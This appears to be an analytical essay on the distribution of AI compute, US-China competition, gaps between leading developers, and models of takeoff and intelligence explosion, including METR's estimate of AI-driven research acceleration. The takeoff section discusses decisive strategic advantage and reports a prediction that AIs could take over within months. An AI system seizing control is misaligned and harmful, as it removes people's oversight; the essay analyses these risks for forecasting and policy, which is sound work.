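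Chip failures look like the harder problem. The machine would hold 2.5 billion H100-equivalents, or over a billion chips if each did a little more than twice the work of an H100. At one failure per chip per year, about 35 chips would break every second, and no run could keep all its chips in lockstep. To limit each learner to 150,000 chips, a size at which a single learner does useful work 88 percent of the time, the developer would need more than 7,000 learners. Douillard and colleagues already saw a small loss of quality with sixteen. Better chips and better ways of merging updates could change this, but thousands of learners is far beyond anything researchers have tested.

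Reinforcement learning offers an easier way to use the whole of such a machine to improve one model. Most of the sites could run copies of the model that attempt problems, and send back only the text of their attempts and the scores. A much smaller group of chips in one region would do the training in the strict sense, using these results to update the weights. The other sites would need the new weights from time to time. For a model with 72 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, sending them over a link like the one that DriveNets announced would take about five seconds.

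## How is the world's compute divided, and how far apart are the leading developers?

One company can make a chip, a second can own it and a third can run its models on it. Compute therefore looks very concentrated or fairly spread out, depending on whether we count makers, owners or users. The table's ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and its usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Both sets are estimates for the end of 2025.

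| Activity | Company or group | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Making EUV machines for chip factories | ASML | all |
| Owning AI chips | Google | about 25 percent |
| Owning AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 71 percent |
| Using AI chips | OpenAI | 10–15 percent |
| Using AI chips | the five leading American developers | probably under half |

Chipmaking is the most concentrated because it takes equipment and skills that very few companies have. Ownership mainly takes money, and the share held by the five large owners has been growing. Epoch AI puts it at 63 percent in early 2024. Nvidia gets only about half of its data center revenue from its four or five largest customers, according to Epoch AI, but Google and Amazon also design their own chips. TPUs provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents.

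Use of compute is more spread out than ownership because the big owners rent out many of their chips and have other work for the rest. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Smaller language model developers and companies working on images, biology or robotics use much of what remains.

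The developers' shares of the compute in use depend on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were already running. If chips took one quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and if they took two quarters, about 12 million. Epoch AI's more recent estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or 51 percent of 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, which suggests the lower share is closer. However, the estimates leave out the chips on which Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Including them could add about a quarter to each developer's total.

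The two largest independent developers have grown quickly since then. Dylan Patel said in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that OpenAI had started the year with 2 GW and Anthropic with less, and that each would end it with more than 5 GW. He expected them to take about 30 percent of the 30 GW the world would add that year. On his figures, their combined share of the world's AI power capacity would rise from about 13 percent to roughly a fifth over the year.

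### Renting from a rival

SpaceX trains its own models, yet it rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Under the terms in May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, is also a SpaceX customer. It reportedly pays $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the usual hourly price, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*.

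A single lease can change the ranking of developers. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. If SpaceX had handed it over to Anthropic in December 2025, Anthropic would have had about 1.5 million H100e and SpaceXAI about 300,000. Anthropic would then have had almost five times as much compute as SpaceXAI, instead of twice as much.

Dylan Patel attributes such deals to differences in what companies can earn from the same chips. A megawatt of compute usually costs a developer $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that earns less from its own models can make more money by renting its chips to Anthropic. This moves compute toward the developers with the best products, even when their rivals built it.

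The owner still has some power over the tenant, because ninety days' notice is shorter than the 100-day training runs in the earlier calculations. SpaceX and Meta also build sites before they have customers, so they can decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out. Dylan Patel considers these two companies the only plausible challengers for third place. Anthropic has spread its risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Tom's Hardware reports, and has begun buying chips to install in rented buildings.

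### From a fifth to four-fifths

Epoch AI worked out what would happen if two developers with 20 percent of the world's compute quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

share after t years = 20 percent × (4/3)^t

The share would reach 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. It would pass 100 percent after about five years and seven months, so at least one of the growth rates would have to change before then.

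The change may come sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total compute grew at that rate while OpenAI and Anthropic still quadrupled theirs each year, their combined share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in three years. But Josh You of Epoch AI found that only Anthropic was raising its compute spending that fast. Better chips would make the two developers' compute grow faster than their spending, but rising rental prices have the opposite effect.

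Once the leading developers use nearly all the world's compute, theirs can grow no faster than the total. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so to keep quadrupling the developers' compute annually, the world's spending on AI hardware would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4/1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the world's present annual output. Epoch AI concludes that growth could continue at that pace only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Otherwise the leading developers' compute would keep growing, but more slowly. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each generation would do more for the same money.

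Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. The table adds up his figures, using the midpoint of each range and starting from 4 GW for the two companies and 30 GW for the world.

| Year | New capacity worldwide | Share that the two take | Their total at year's end | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30 percent | 13 GW | 22 percent |
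| 2027 | 50 GW | 45 percent | 36 GW | 32 percent |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 75 percent | 88 GW | 49 percent |

Newer chips do more computing per watt, and the two companies would have a large share of the newest ones. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, their 49 percent of the power would provide about 57 percent of the computing.

The prediction depends heavily on how much of 2028's new capacity the two companies take. If they took half instead of three-quarters, they would end up with about 43 percent of the computing. Dylan Patel himself thought they could take 70 to 80 percent only by paying $25–50 million per megawatt. They could afford such prices if their models kept earning more, but safety rules or regulation might keep them from selling their best models. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much of their capacity.

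### The United States and China

All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100e, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes.

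| Where China's compute comes from | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | In Epoch AI's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | yes |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | yes |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 200,000 | no |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | no |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | no |

The first two rows add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide, so the two sources nearly agree about the chips that both count. Smuggled and rented chips, the hardest to count, make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total. News of one smuggling case worth $2.6 billion raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working separately, started from the compute that Chinese models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Both estimates have such wide margins that the close match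 may be partly luck.

A developer in Beijing could train a model on rented chips entirely inside one data center in Malaysia, and would wait only a fraction of a second longer for progress reports. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because the chips are far away, but distance causes problems only between chips that work on the same run. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that American rules have stopped Chinese companies from owning the best American chips but not from renting them through the cloud.

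#### Chip output

China is further behind in making new chips than in the compute it can use. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output amounts to 0.88 million H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. McGuire reached about the same percentage for 2026 even assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

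Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million 2026 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

To see what happens next, Epoch AI split the production gap into two factors, assuming that Huawei uses only high-bandwidth memory made in China.

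| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute produced | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. In 2028, Huawei would still make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or about 3 percent measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

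Dylan Patel is more optimistic about China. He expects it to add 5 to 10 GW of domestically made chips in 2028 and thinks it could add 50 GW in 2029, some of it imported. He estimates that those 50 GW would be equivalent to about 20 GW of American chips. His forecast covers all Chinese chipmakers and Epoch AI's covers only Huawei, which explains only part of the difference.

The Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia runs on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 1,180 per megawatt, so Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same peak speed. In early November Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. That share has since fallen to about 5.5 percent because Colossus 2 has grown, but another building should open at Horinger in late December and bring it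 back to 7 percent. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e by early 2028, about 4 percent of what Meta plans for Hyperion.

#### What export controls have done

In 2022 China was adding 30 to 35 percent of the world's new AI compute, according to Dylan Patel. Its share is now below 10 percent. The United States began restricting sales in October 2022, when it barred exports of Nvidia's A100 and better chips to China. Nvidia then made slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and the American government restricted those a year later. Controls on chipmaking equipment may have mattered even more in the long run. Without ASML's best machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that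 fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's on a similar process.

The controls explain only part of the gap. Dylan Patel also credits American investors, who have been more willing than Chinese investors to bet huge sums on AI companies. Software also holds Chinese developers back. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

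Some chips also reach China despite the export controls. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A change in US export policy could close part of the gap much faster than Chinese factories can. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would provide more compute than China will be able to produce in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. They would also provide slightly more than all the compute ChinaTalk estimates China already has, including smuggled and rented chips. But in August 2026 Dylan Patel said China's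 purchases from Nvidia were still quite small.

### How many months apart are the models?

A lead in compute matters less if rivals can match each new model soon after it appears. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress, and it is within the margin of error. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. OpenAI was the third company to lead the index within ten months, after Google and Anthropic.

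Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, are a little further behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that these models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. On cybersecurity tasks, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026.

The best open-weight model on those cybersecurity tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. China was therefore at most six to seven months behind the best public American models in that field, and less if a Chinese company had a better closed model. The lag could be different in other fields.

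This lag is surprisingly short given the difference in compute. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have 100 to 200 MW each. Anthropic's 5 GW would be 25 to 50 times as much. But he also says that Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 MW over about two months. A Chinese developer could in principle attempt a run of that size if it stopped almost everything else. It lacks the compute to run thousands of experiments beforehand and serve millions of customers afterward. It can reduce the number of experiments it needs by copying American developers, but only after they have found what works.

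All these comparisons use public models, but the companies have better ones they have not released. In August 2026 Dylan Patel said the best model in the world had been trained in February. OpenAI had not yet released Astra, and he believed Anthropic was holding back the next version of Mythos. A six-month delay is longer than the measured gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, and about as long as the gap between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity. A company that waits six months to release a model can therefore look level with one that is six months behind it but releases immediately.

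Either side in any of these comparisons could have a hidden lead, since Chinese companies may also keep their best models private. American companies probably have more reason to delay releases, because they face more pressure over safety and can use a strong model to improve their own research. An unreleased model also gives a company little advantage while it goes unused. Dylan Patel noted that even OpenAI's staff were not yet using Astra widely.

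### One discovery, two companies

New results in mathematics and computer science occasionally show what these internal models can do. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. To refute the hypothesis, a model had to find a method that takes 2^(f(n)) steps, where f(n) grows more slowly than n.

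Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found the core of such a method on October 16, with no human input. OpenAI published its refutation on October 26, too late for Anthropic's model to have learned the method from that paper. But OpenAI's model must have found its proof before publication, so the two discoveries may have been less than ten days apart, or OpenAI's may have come first.

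This is good evidence, which public releases can't provide, that the two companies' best internal models could do similar work in the same month, at least in theoretical computer science. But it is only one case, and coincidences attract attention. A fair test would also count the results that one company's model found and the other's tried and failed to find, but companies rarely announce failures. Rumors could also have helped, because a company that hears a rival has solved a famous problem may use its own chips to work on the same problem.

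A second case may be the two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture that Quanta Magazine reported in December 2026. The conjecture is about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. The proofs would be further evidence of a close race only if different companies' models found them independently.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a lot in common, which makes such coincidences more likely. Both train transformers with reinforcement learning, which works well for mathematical proofs, and both choose their targets from the same short list of famous open problems. Both rent chips from Amazon and Google and use Nvidia's, so they get each new generation at about the same time. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and companies still compete for the same people.

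These shared causes support Sutskever's expectation that several comparable AIs will appear at roughly the same time. They do not depend on equal compute, since Anthropic has kept pace with OpenAI while spending less. But chips, methods and people have to keep moving between companies. If a developer made an advance that its rivals could not buy, read about or acquire by hiring its staff, their record of keeping up under the old conditions would be weak evidence of how soon they could catch up.

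## Could one system pull far ahead of the others?

The leading developers have stayed within months of each other while people have done most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, the company with the best AI could improve it fastest and turn a small lead into a large one. This feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further, is called an intelligence explosion. For almost two decades, people who study AI have disagreed about whether such a loop would put one system far ahead of the rest or advance many together.

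### The takeoff debate

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, who was already warning of the dangers of advanced AI, expected a local takeoff, in which one project's AI would become able to improve its own design. Each improvement would help it find the next, and within weeks or even hours it could be far ahead of everyone else. He thought a moderate pace unlikely because a process that builds on its own results tends either to die out or to accelerate sharply. Hanson expected diffuse growth. He argued that most innovations are small and come from many places, and that firms buy or copy one another's. Farming and industry, he noted, each made the world economy grow far faster than before, but no single tribe or company outgrew all the others combined.

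Events so far give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies are advancing side by side with similar methods, and each needs billions of dollars of equipment that others make, much as Hanson would expect. But a handful of companies make most of the progress, and they make it with general models rather than thousands of specialized products, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

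In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the length of a project's lead with the length of the takeoff. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If the takeoff lasts days, a lead of a few months is enough, because the leader finishes its takeoff before the runner-up begins. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up. A takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome. In the past technology races that Bostrom examined, the runner-up usually arrived a few months to a few years after the leader. In September 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks on Epoch AI's index, so by this reasoning a takeoff would have to be very fast for such a lead to be decisive.

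Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) challenged this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the last 300 years, Kokotajlo argued, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expressed this in Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

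1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point lead gives a 91 percent chance of winning, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in a future that fast at 30 percent or more.

A project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most innovations to build on, so it works slightly faster than any single rival and its stock of secrets keeps growing. Leaks could stop this, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

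Christiano expected several projects to have AI that is fairly good at improving AI before any had AI that is extremely good at it. According to the notes in *Soft-hard takeoff*, he probably reasoned that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back. Weaker projects could also join forces against the front-runner. But he mainly doubted that a company could pull far ahead. He agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated.

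Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's prediction in November 2026 that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This forecast does not imply that a single system would lead, since AIs from several companies could advance together.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months behind. The leader's advantage at any moment depends on how fast both are improving:

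advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Example | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | training compute since 2020 | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 months | length of tasks that models can do | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | hypothetical | 8 times |
| 1 week | hypothetical | about 8,000 times |

The second doubling time comes from *METR Time Horizons* and applies to coding tasks and models released in 2025. In every row, the rival needs three months to reach the leader's present level. The gap between what the two systems can do on a given day can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant. On a chart showing only the lag in months, the race could look stable while the leader's advantage grew from 1.5-fold to 8-fold.

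But the lag may not stay constant. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his 2019 argument because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas in a field that discovers 10 a year, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 secret ideas.

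He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds becomes much smaller.

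Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff spread over many projects makes a decisive advantage unlikely. The share of progress that one project keeps to itself therefore matters a great deal. He thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its share of the relevant research could be much higher, since most of the world's chips do other work. A reader asked him whether a lead in ideas, rather than a lead in time, might win wars. Kokotajlo thought this might be the better model, which would make his correction less reassuring.

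### When does progress feed on itself?

Economists describe an intelligence explosion with a model of research in which ideas get harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort. In a simple version,

growth rate of S = c × R × S^(−1/r)

Here c is a constant and r measures the returns to research. Each time S doubles, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep progress at the same pace. As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them.

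Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−1/r). If r is above 1, progress accelerates, because the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

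The table applies this to two companies on the same path, three months apart. It assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes three months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 at the start.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software gain after 18 months | Value of the lead after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 21-fold | 1.4 times |
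| 1 | the same | 64-fold | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | about 590-fold | 5 times |

So a fixed lead becomes more valuable when progress is accelerating and less valuable when it is slowing. In the last row, the formula reaches infinity after about 27 months, so some limit that it leaves out must take over before then.

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has tried to estimate r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows every outcome in the table. They also considered how much AI would speed up research at first and how far software could improve. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress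 more than ten years into less than one.

Davidson had earlier built a model in which growing compute also drives the takeoff. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach clearly superhuman AI. Progress in the model has no sudden jump, but a rival one year behind would trail by about a third of that three-year period.

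### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The model above leaves out experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software alone cannot add chips. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

L is the amount of research labor, by people or AI, and K is the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. The weights of one half are only for illustration. If σ is zero, the scarcer input limits research effort, and adding more of the other has no effect. If σ is large, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The table shows how research effort changes when labor grows and compute stays the same.

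| σ | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times the research effort | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on staff, pay and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how the companies' mix of people and chips changed as the relative price of the two changed. In the basic version of the analysis, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion on a fixed stock of chips if r were high enough. In the second version, it was about zero, which would rule one out.

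The basic version counts all research compute, while the second counts how many experiments near the scale of the best current models that compute could support. The number of such experiments grew much more slowly, because the best models grew almost as fast as the companies' compute. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to decide between the two versions.

Other evidence is mixed. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small experiments can miss the most valuable improvements. But better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and millions of AI researchers could prepare and analyze experiments more carefully than people do now. Even with σ below 1, a large speed-up is possible if compute has less weight than labor. With σ at 0.5 and a weight of one tenth for compute, unlimited labor would raise research effort tenfold, compared with twofold under equal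 weights.

σ also affects which company would win. If labor and chips are poor substitutes, the company with the most chips for experiments has an advantage that a slightly smarter model can't overcome, and no company can pull ahead faster than it can acquire chips. If they are good substitutes, a company with a better AI researcher could progress faster than a rival with a much larger cluster.

### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

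The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure includes three models that Anthropic had not released.

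METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. People still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI working entirely alone would soon contribute more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

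Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

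If labor really grew 12-fold and the number of experiments stayed the same, the formula for research effort gives a 1.8-fold increase with σ at 0.5 and a 3.5-fold increase with σ at 1. If half of all progress came from training compute, and growth in that compute did not accelerate, overall progress would then be 1.4 or 2.2 times as fast. METR's figures imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which is between those two values, so they don't settle how easily labor can replace compute.

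Code output is another poor guide. Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only so far. If coding had taken half of the researchers' time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code, or that researchers can use code in place of other work.

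#### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (This is 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent under the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

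All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' research taste (judgment about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
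| Extend the trend in how much of its R&D Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same few months of data from one company. When Lifland and colleagues also required the full model to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, its forecast moved later. They published quickly, warned that the modeling might contain errors, and had not worked out why their earlier model was so wrong.

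Forecasts of how much AI will raise the value of people's work depend heavily on the curve the forecaster chooses. In a survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) recommend extrapolating the gain above 1, which grew from 0.3 to 1.0 over that year. If the gain grew by the same factor again, work in March 2027 would be 4.3 times as valuable as without AI, whereas the respondents forecast 2.5 times.

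#### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. Benchmarks also favor tasks that a program can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press) reports METR's caveats that messier work may not have accelerated as much and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than the scores suggested.

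In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research is much messier than the benchmarks. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts had implied. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, but a weaker one to METR's finding that models are improving faster, because AI can speed up research a good deal even if it does only short tasks.

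Some of the acceleration may come from new training methods. Progress sped up when reasoning models appeared, although Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures. METR's baseline starts about six months before those models appeared, so a comparison with 2026 could credit AI assistance with some of the gains that came from the new methods.

People also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR trial that Kokotajlo described to podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but thought they were working faster. Today's models are far better, but self-reports could still overstate the benefit.

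Mowshowitz takes the acceleration seriously and still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50 percent. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in that conclusion.

This evidence does not yet show one company pulling away. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold for Anthropic alone to 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4, Anthropic would gain about four months on the rival every year. But METR offers two other explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or rivals may tune their models more closely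 to benchmarks.

### What makes a lead grow or shrink

#### Revenue and chips

A better model earns more money, which buys more chips for the next model. This loop favors the company with the best product at the moment, even if it started with less compute, so it can close a rival's lead before opening a new one in the other direction. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic would go from spending nearly 60 percent as much as OpenAI in 2026 to slightly more in 2028.

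Shared suppliers limit how far the leader can pull ahead, because chipmakers and cloud companies have good reason not to depend on a single customer. This limit applies only while the leader needs new chips, and an intelligence explosion driven by software would run on chips the company already had.

#### Secrecy

A company can keep its best model to itself and use it for research, while rivals see only what it releases. METR's assessment covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Secrecy also prevents distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the company's model.

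Anthropic's redactions suggest that it believes it knows something valuable that its rivals don't. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that this would increase the risks METR worries about, though he acknowledged that the details were also commercially sensitive. Withholding them can therefore serve safety while also widening a lead.

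If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would understand the latest methods, so staff who changed jobs would take less knowledge to rivals.

#### Spies and states

Theft could quickly erase a lead in model capability. Security staff at AI companies told Kokotajlo that China had probably penetrated their companies already and could take what it really wanted. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights, if an American company built one soon. A stolen model is as capable as the original, but the thief can run only as many copies as its chips allow. Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, so even after a theft they would run fewer copies of the AI researcher and fewer experiments.

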